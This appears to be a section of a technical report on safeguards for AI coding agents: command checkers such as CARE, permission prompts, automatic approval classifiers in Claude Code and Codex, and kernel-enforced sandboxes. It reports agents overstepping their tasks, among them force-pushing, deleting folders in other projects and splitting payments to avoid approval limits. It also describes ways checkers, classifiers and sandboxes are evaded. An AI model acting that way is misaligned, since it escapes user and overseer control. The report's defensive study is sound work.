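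The score of 115 out of 116 probably overstates how well SaSh works, because the researchers drew up its list of bug types after reviewing the same collection of scripts. But they have also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, which is good evidence that the method works on other scripts. A clean result doesn't prove that a script is safe. SaSh repeats most loops only three times and treats any command without a description as having no effect, so it can't assess a project's own test program.

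The one bug the checker missed was in a script that deleted a folder its user had specified. Other scripts do this on purpose, and warning about it each time would make the useful warnings hard to find. Whether the deletion was a mistake depended on what the user expected, which the script did not record.

### How CARE scores a command

An agent's harness must check each command before it runs, and the command is often a single line that no one has seen before. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for this situation and cites a 2025 flaw in Claude Code as evidence that people can write harmful commands in forms that a text check misreads.

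CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, without running any of it. This step, called canonicalization, strips outer wrappers and makes quotation marks consistent. CARE then parses the result into a syntax tree, a structured map of the command's programs, arguments and operators. If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk term, CARE denies the command. Otherwise it calculates four scores, each between 0 and 1.

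| Score | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The kind of action the program performs | `ls` 0.00, `cp` 0.15, `curl` 0.40, `sudo` 0.75 |
| Path | The most sensitive file named, and whether the command reads or writes it | Project file 0, reading a system setting 0.10, writing one 0.70, reading or writing cloud keys 0.85 |
| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 rules for known risky commands | Copying files to another machine 0.75 |
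| Structure | The riskiest feature of the syntax | Ordinary pipe 0.05, command substitution 0.30 |

The meaning score can rise with particular options or targets. Most of the pattern rules come from two public catalogues of attack methods, and CARE gives these more weight than the 16 rules its developers wrote themselves. It combines the scores as follows:

```
score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
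```

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. It sends commands in between to a language model for judgement, but denies them outright if they match a strong rule from a public catalogue, belong to a high-risk class with a meaning score of at least 0.70, or touch protected files in certain ways. These overrides matter because the overall score is an average, which can dilute strong evidence. For example, a command with the maximum meaning score of 1 and no other warning signs scores only 0.30 overall, which is below the threshold for denial.

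Liu and colleagues work through an ordinary command that copies a finished build to another computer:

```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

CARE classes `rsync` as a network transfer, so its meaning score is 0.40. The paths are harmless and score 0. The rule about copying files between machines gives a pattern score of 0.75, and the simple structure scores 0. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. No override applies, so CARE sends the command to the model with its scores and the matching rules. The model is instructed to return "dangerous" when unsure. It returns "safe", and the copy goes ahead.

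The formula treats unfamiliar programs leniently. A program missing from CARE's list of about 250 gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total, and it runs if there is no other warning sign. An allowlist would block it or require approval.

### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. They compared it with several other checkers, including one that sent every command to a language model.

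| Checker | Dangerous commands detected | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| Model judge for every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its model judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked three safe ones. Its model judge played a small part, reviewing only 23 of the 117 commands in the middle band, while the overrides settled the other 94. The judge confirmed 20 denials and released three commands, all harmless uses of `rsync`. Three commands are too few to show that the judge reliably helps.

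The researchers also removed one part at a time from the version without a judge. Detection fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the meaning score, to 52.73% without the path score and to 60.91% without the pattern rules. Removing the structural analysis lowered it by less than three percentage points. CARE's detection therefore depends mostly on recognising what a program does and which files it names. Lowering the threshold for automatic approval from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.82%, but CARE then blocked 23.10% of safe commands.

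CARE did worse on most of the commands from outside sources than in its main test. Liu and colleagues report this as an F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct. CARE's F1 was 85.64% in the main test, but 68.91% on misuses of ordinary Unix programs and 66.33% on published attack code. Simple text patterns scored 81.52% on the attack code, because much of it contains easily recognisable commands. On deliberately disguised commands, CARE scored 88.62%, slightly higher than in the main test.

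Across these outside sets, CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of safe commands, roughly ten times its rate in the main test. Some increase was to be expected, because the sets deliberately included safe commands that look dangerous, such as deleting temporary files. But an agent that tidies folders will issue many such commands.

Another test used 600 commands that a language model had written in response to harmful requests. With no checker, 74.83% of them ran successfully in an isolated environment. CARE reduced this to 52.50%, and CARE without its judge reduced it further, to 37.33%. The judge had approved many commands that the fixed rules would have stopped. The same model had written the commands, and the researchers suspect that this made the judge more lenient. Leaving the judge out is probably better for a developer who worries more about attacks than interruptions.

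### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

Two-fifths of the commands in the main test were dangerous. In ordinary use the share is surely far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. At CARE's measured rates:

- it catches 10 × 0.7591, or about 8, of the dangerous commands
- it blocks 9,990 × 0.0091, or about 91, of the safe ones.

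Only about one in 13 of CARE's alarms is correct, even though it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of safe commands. Safe commands outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even this small error rate produces most of the alarms. A model judge that checked every command would do much worse, raising about 7 correct alarms and 1,124 false ones.

In a milder example from Liu and colleagues, 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE catches about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and blocks 90 safe ones, so nearly half of its alarms are correct. They point out that no one can determine the true share of dangerous commands for a given use from public data. CARE's false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on three mistakes in 329 commands. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, or about 30 to 260 false alarms in this example.

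How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If the harness blocks the command, the agent can often find another way to do the job. In a test on 300 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each, the agent completed 65.33% both with CARE and without it. If each alarm goes to a person instead, they review about 99 of every 10,000 commands rather than all of them. But someone who finds that twelve alarms in thirteen are false may stop reading them carefully.

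### Where text checks are useful

A check that takes about two milliseconds and stops three-quarters of the dangerous commands in a test is worth having, especially against honest mistakes. It also records why it allowed or blocked each command. Rules work best when they allow a short list of fixed commands with plain arguments and send everything else to a person.

The remaining quarter is a serious problem if someone is trying to cause harm, because one missed command may be enough. Limits on file and network access that must always hold belong in a sandbox, where the kernel can enforce them regardless of the command's text. CARE also judges each command separately and never receives the user's request, unlike approval systems that have a model read the whole session.

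For Dana's log cleanup, a rule can require an approval prompt whenever `find` has the `-delete` option. A checker can confirm that the command names only her project's log folder, but neither shows whether she still needs any of those logs.

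## Permission prompts and automatic approval

Only Dana knows whether she still needs her old logs, so a harness can show her a permission prompt and let her decide. At first, Anthropic let Claude Code read files freely but required a person's approval before it could write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Within weeks the company noticed approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from having to approve too many actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built second models that answer most of these prompts for the user.

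### What the user approves

A permission prompt can cover a single command, a file change, a plan or a whole session. For a file change, the harness can show a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. For a plan, the agent lists its intended steps and the user approves them together, as in the coding agent Devin. A user who switches prompts off approves the whole session in advance. Approving more at once means fewer interruptions, but the user decides with less information, because an agent chooses many of its commands only after seeing the results of earlier ones.

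Approvals also differ in how long they last. "Allow once" covers one action, while other options cover the rest of the session or save a permanent rule. A lasting approval saves time if later actions resemble the first, but it is dangerous if it covers much more than the action the user had in mind.

When a user refuses a request, a harness can stop and wait for instructions, or it can tell the model about the refusal and let it try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests from Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent that is refused access to a password file may still look for the password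 elsewhere, which the user could prevent by ruling out anything that requires the password.

### Why a command line hides its effect

Most permission prompts in commercial products show the raw command on one line. Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks this among the least informative designs. Diffs and plans give the user more information, but products use them for file edits and planning, not for shell commands.

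A person who reads a command line, like a program that checks its text, can't see the values of variables or the code inside a script. Zhong and colleagues traced some of their reports to permission prompts that left out such details. Even when the line shows everything relevant, the user has to know the shell's language. Anthropic's example is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes files ending in `.tmp` from the current directory and its subdirectories. The company says that nobody should expect an office worker without technical training to judge such a command.

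A harness could also show what a command would do. For Dana's cleanup, it could run the same search without `-delete`, count the results and ask her to approve "Permanently delete 212 files from app/logs", with a list she can open. It should then delete exactly the files on the list, because a second search might match others. This works because `find` can search without deleting. A command such as `npm test` has no harmless version to run first, so the harness would have to run it on an isolated copy of the project and report what changed.

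Some actions are harmful only in combination. Reading a customer list and posting a message may each be fine, but together they can leak the list. One interface in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore links each request to the earlier steps that affect its consequences. It contains the same facts as a chronological log, but the user doesn't have to find the connection between them.

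How clearly a permission prompt displays an action doesn't matter if the harness approves the action without showing a prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulated attack in which an agent split a large payment into small ones that the rules allowed without approval. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers set a limit on the total.

### How closely people read prompts

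Earlier research on phone permissions and browser warnings found that people often give them little attention, and less as the warnings repeat. Agents can produce far more requests than a phone. Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

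The high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for actions the user would not want. A perfectly careful user would approve the other 990, or 99%, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. The gap in approval rates between commands and plans is also weak evidence of carelessness, because a plan contains many choices and gives people more to disagree with. Measuring how carefully people review prompts requires including some that they should clearly refuse.

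Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

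The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than Dana would be on her own laptop and may partly explain their low overall refusal rate. But even if owners of real projects refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

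Clearer wording alone does not stop people from approving actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel and email. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, but participants who had to approve each action still approved these seven 40% of the time.

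Many of these approvals were probably reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The approval rate falls to about 32% when that call is excluded. No real money or messages were at stake either. Still, about a third of participants allowed the agent to read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet.

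A second group in Yan's experiment had help from a model, which sent all seven of these actions to the users for approval, and they approved 46%. A third group set standing rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for anything that spent money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, an average of 10.9 rather than 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of the difference in approval arises because the rules blocked actions for people who chose "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups were not fully randomized. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that people will read prompts carefully when there are fewer of them.

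People also configure their agents to show fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written their own allow rules for Bash. Many of these rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, let the agent run any code in a general-purpose language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

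Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be watching the overall direction of the work and stepping in when it goes off course. This can catch a bad design before the agent has built much of it, but it is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. It also becomes harder when several agents work at once.

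### What developers report about their own habits

Two studies from late 2026 asked developers how they handle permission prompts. In one, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

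A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another said that with a deadline three hours away, he would read nothing and ship the code if it worked in a test. The researchers conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. This is a problem for any system that learns what to permit from a user's past answers.

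The respondents were more definite about what they wouldn't allow. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it run commands as root. Only 23% ruled out deletion altogether, though 69% were less willing to approve deleting files than other actions. Several interviewees cared whether they could undo the action. A prompt could show whether a deleted file can be restored, and from where.

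These answers describe what people believe they do, and came from volunteers the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media. Seventy percent said they pay close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers were a different group doing a different task, but their results are a reason to doubt that figure.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. They surveyed users of coding agents in August and September, and kept 203 responses after removing many that were incomplete, hurried or suspicious. The survey listed seven kinds of action, including reading secret files, using the internet and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from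 21% for secret files to 36% for the internet and other connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer may check every line of a new program yet pay little attention to a file-upload command the agent runs while writing it. The upload leaves no trace in the code, so reviewing the code later won't reveal it.

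Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether developers heard about problems before or after they began approving actions this way, so the gap doesn't mean that hearing about problems makes people careless. Developers who give agents more freedom may simply encounter more problems.

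In the survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action unread, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and they propose similar previews for actions. They have not yet tested whether previews lead to better decisions. They also point out that approving without close review can be sensible when an action is familiar or low in risk, so some of the unread approval the survey measures is harmless.

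### Limiting what "always allow" means

One response to fatigue is to make lasting approvals safer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to services such as email, file search or a terminal, and many harnesses let a user approve an MCP tool once or always. If Dana always allows a file-reading tool while the agent is looking at source code, the agent can later use the same tool to read her passwords. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) presents ConLeash, which sits between an agent and its MCP tools and limits the scope of each "always allow".

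ConLeash describes each request by four properties:

- where the data comes from
- where the result goes
- whether the data is sensitive
- what the action does, such as reading or writing.

An earlier approval covers a new request only if the new request is no broader than the approved one in any of the four respects. The user can also limit an approval to particular files or folders.

Li and colleagues give the example of an agent answering a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search for prices, and the user allows searches anywhere in `/project/sales/`. Later searches in that folder run without a prompt, but ConLeash prompts the user again when the agent tries to search `/home/`, which is outside the approved scope. The user has also set a fixed rule against sending files from outside `/project/` to external recipients, and no earlier approval can override it. If the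 agent compresses a private file and tries to email the archive, ConLeash still treats the contents as sensitive and blocks the message.

A language model first works out the four properties, which takes 4.69 seconds on average. Fixed rules then compare them with earlier approvals, which takes 8.2 milliseconds. An impatient user would notice the first delay, but the researchers expect to avoid most of it by preparing the answers in advance. The model can also get the properties wrong. It must infer a shell command's effect from the text, so it can miss what code hidden in a script would do.

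The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their definition, 291 of these went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash flagged 278. Claude Code's auto mode blocked six, and an ordinary "always allow" for each tool stopped none. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as a local file operation, while ConLeash flagged it.

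A request can exceed an earlier approval and still be harmless. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not changes of scope, so this result doesn't show that it missed 285 dangerous actions. Li and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary.

Sixteen people also tried ConLeash, each completing three tasks with it and three with a conventional prompt that offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow" for a whole tool. The researchers varied the order and which tasks went with which prompt. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the conventional prompt. ConLeash handled 41.9% of tool calls without asking again, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it.

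Before the tasks, 13 of the 16 participants said they had a habit of choosing "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. During the study, participants rarely chose "always allow" on the conventional prompt, but they may have been more careful because a researcher was on a video call with them.

Sixteen people are too few for a reliable estimate of how common the habit is. Even in a random sample, 13 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57% to 93%. These participants were volunteers from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, which adds uncertainty. The difference in how people used the two prompts is more convincing, because each person tried both and 15 of the 16 showed the same pattern. But this result shows only how people granted permission in a one-hour session. Testing whether ConLeash prevents damage would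 require following people for weeks, long enough for them to tire of its prompts too.

### How auto mode reviews an action

ConLeash still relies on a person to set the scope. Auto mode gives most decisions to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview to Team plan customers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

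An action passes through up to three tiers. In the first, Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with actions that the user's rules permit. It suspends very broad rules, including those that allow any Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the review. In the second tier, it allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse with version control. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier in the third tier. The user's deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply before the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

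The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without an explanation, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage examines the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves time because most actions need only the quick check.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. For Dana's cleanup, they would receive her request to delete old logs as well as the `find` command, whereas CARE receives only the command. The instructions tell the classifier to consider what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier should judge the script's contents. It should also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting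 a whole batch of them.

Anthropic removes the agent's own prose before the classifier reads the session. An agent trying to finish its task might wrongly state that the user had approved a deletion or owned a folder, and the classifier might allow an action based on that claim. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. Before the agent reads those results, a separate check scans them for such instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

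Without the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels job `abc123` found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Even so, Anthropic found that adding this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that was given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

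When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way and not try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A mistaken refusal therefore usually requires one extra attempt and doesn't stop the task.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic has published several sets of results:

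| Test | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

The two stages explain much of the trade-off in the first two rows. With the quick stage alone, auto mode would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of overeager ones. The second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms, but its reasoning also leads it to allow some dangerous actions. Because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, many of the remaining blocks are still likely to be mistakes.

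The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases are valuable because they happened in real work, but they include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. The commands in the tester study were probably less related to the task, which may have made them easier to recognise.

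In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. It made similar mistakes when the user had approved a comparable action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

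Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the current state of the project before a git command that could discard unsaved work, and information about whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. It also added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

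Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, attacked the classifier before and after some of these changes. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never been given, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that Anthropic had fixed more than the examples it was shown. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so these rates are a poor guide to its performance in ordinary use.

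Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect different people or projects. The result agrees with the experiment on paid testers, where the comparison used the same commands.

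### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside, for example to use the network. With Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

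The main difference from auto mode is in what the reviewer reads.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, and other actions that no rule already allows | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| Information used | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and tool results |
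| Repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Codex's reviewer can check whether a job number came from a real list, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent could have written to persuade it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the reviewer does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. They add that it could miss a model that hides its intentions, either by making a harmful request look ordinary or by doing the harm inside the sandbox. The two miss rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which product is safer.

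Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resist prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode off, so nearly all of the difference came from the models. Auto-review appears to have reduced the success rate more for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test, so its current rate may differ.

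### When to ask a person

The best argument for human approval is that users know things they never told the agent. A user may know that a colleague needs an old branch on Friday, or that a database that looks unused holds the only copy of some records. The most common failure of auto mode also concerns what the user meant, and the user can clear that up with one answer.

Accountability is another reason to have a person approve commands. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer will want to know who allowed it, and a company can't hold a classifier responsible. An approval shows that a named person accepted the risk. It means much less if that person was answering the fiftieth prompt of the day or couldn't understand the command, because the record then identifies someone to blame even though nobody made a real decision.

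An automatic reviewer does not tire in long sessions and can check details that a tired person would skip, such as whether a repository is public. The evidence strongly favours it for Claude Code users who approve nearly everything or have turned prompts off. It is less clearly better than a person who reads every command carefully. When Anthropic published the 17% figure, it called auto mode arguably a step backwards for such people, and it still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier also repeats its mistakes, so a disguised command that gets past it may work against many of its users, whereas a command that one inattentive person approves may be caught by the next.

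A practical approach is to base the type of approval on how often an action occurs and how easily it can be undone. Reading project files and making edits that version control can undo need no prompt. Automatic review suits the many shell commands that are usually harmless but occasionally dangerous. A person should decide on rare actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, such as deleting production data, overwriting shared history, publishing something or spending money. Those prompts should show the action's effect and whether it can be reversed. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cutting the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

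Some decisions suit neither permission prompts nor automatic approval. An office worker who can't read shell commands gains little from approving them, so Anthropic argues that an administrator should set fixed limits for such users. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the employee pasted in a stranger's instructions, so both the employee and any check based on the user's wishes would have had reason to allow the upload.

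Dana's cleanup falls near the middle. She explicitly asked for the deletion and the files are hers, so there is good reason for a classifier to allow it. Suppose, though, the folder also holds the only record of a break-in six weeks ago. The classifier has no way to detect this, but Dana knows it and might remember in time if a prompt listed the files by name and date.

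## Sandboxes enforced by the operating system

A person or a classifier will sometimes approve the wrong command. A sandbox limits the damage by restricting the files, network hosts and system functions that a command can reach while it runs. Many coding agents now come with one. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### Why the wording of a command stops mattering

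Each of these commands deletes `notes.txt`:

```
rm notes.txt
find . -name notes.txt -delete
python3 -c 'import os; os.remove("notes.txt")'
```

A text check has to recognise all three commands, and there are many other ways to write the same thing. But `rm`, `find` and Python all remove the file through a kernel system call in the unlink family. If the kernel forbids this process from removing files from that folder, all three commands fail. The same rule applies to scripts that no checker has read. Any program that the command starts inherits the restriction, so the malicious build script behind `cargo build` would run under the same limits as `cargo`.

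A rule enforced by the kernel still has gaps. If the rule allows deletion in a folder, it allows mistaken deletions there too. It also covers only what the restricted processes do themselves. If a command can send requests to a program outside the sandbox, such as a database server, that program acts on them with its own authority and may become a confused deputy. The kernel is also a very large program with bugs, and an attacker who exploits one may escape its rules. Sandboxes differ a good deal in how much of the host computer's kernel they leave exposed.

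### Restrictions on the host's own kernel

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes a separate view of one part of the system. A mount namespace gives them their own arrangement of files and folders, and a process namespace prevents them from finding or stopping programs outside it. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside world.

Bubblewrap is a small tool that sets up namespaces for a single command and does not need root. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the sandbox starts with an empty filesystem, and the caller adds the folders the command should have. If the caller leaves out Dana's photographs, no path inside the sandbox leads to them. Bubblewrap also prevents the command from gaining extra privileges through programs such as `sudo`. But it has no security policy of its own, and its documentation, which Debian distributes, warns that the level of protection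 depends entirely on the arguments the caller passes. The command still shares the host's kernel and every folder the caller added.

Landlock is part of the Linux kernel that leaves files where they are and adds rules about access to them. The *landlock(7)* page on linuxmanpag.es explains that each rule ties access rights, such as reading files or creating directories, to a folder and everything beneath it. A process applies the rules to itself, and every process it later starts inherits them. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes the goal as restricting ambient rights, which this report calls ambient authority. Landlock can only take access away, because the kernel allows an operation only if the account's ordinary permissions and every layer of Landlock rules allow it. The process still shares the kernel with the host, along with any system functions the rules don't cover.

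Seccomp filters system calls with a short program that the kernel runs at each call, and it can refuse calls the process doesn't need. The filter can check the call's number and simple numeric arguments, but it can't read a file name, because programs pass names as memory addresses. Seccomp is therefore better at blocking new network connections than at restricting a process to one folder. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) describes a mode in which Codex uses seccomp to block direct connections, so that traffic has to go through a supervised proxy. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted call.

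On a Mac, Seatbelt provides much of this sandboxing. The harness starts a command with a profile that lists permitted operations, and the macOS kernel enforces the profile on that command and its child processes. Codex has a profile for each of its sandbox modes. Here too, the command runs on the host's kernel and can access anything the profile allows.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

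A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in namespaces, usually with limits on memory and processor time. From inside, it looks like a separate computer, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) found that querying the kernel version inside a container from the product Daytona returned exactly the host's version. If an ordinary program can exploit a flaw in that kernel, a program in the container may be able to as well.

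gVisor puts another program between the command and the host's kernel. This program, the Sentry, intercepts every system call and handles it with its own code for files, networking and memory, as Docker explains. When it needs the host, for example to read from a disk, it makes a heavily restricted call. An attacker would normally have to break the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can use. In return, the Sentry's own correctness becomes critical to security, a point that Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* makes.

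A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel. The processor and a program called the hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, separate the VM from the host. An agent that gained full control of the VM's kernel would still have to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. The VM and the host share the hypervisor, any virtual devices, and any folders and network connections the user has made available. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts quickly. Amazon uses Firecracker microVMs to run customers' code.

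Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured five products in their default settings on one Linux server. They ran the same data-analysis program 100 times in each and recorded which types of system call the isolating software made to the host. They also took 14 kernel features, each linked to a family of past attacks, and counted how many the sandboxed code could reach.

| Product | Isolation | Types of host system call | Types its seccomp filter allows | Risky features reachable |
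|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | Filter present, size unknown | 12 of 14 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 55 | 7 of 14 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | No filter | 11 of 14 |
| gVisor | Sentry | 41 | 84 | 5 of 14 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter | 11 of 14 |

The three microVMs used the fewest types of host call, as their design would suggest. But Arrakis did worst on reachable features, partly because its default setup exposed the interface for running further VMs. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and an attacker who breaks the kernel inside a microVM still has to escape the VM. Still, the results show that knowing a product runs in a microVM is not enough to judge its security.

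Prompt updates also matter. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw, but the products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions.

### Building one sandbox step by step

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) gives a compact recipe for a sandbox that combines namespaces with Landlock and needs neither Docker nor root. Su and Wen were training a model by letting it practise shell tasks, which meant running many commands that nobody had reviewed.

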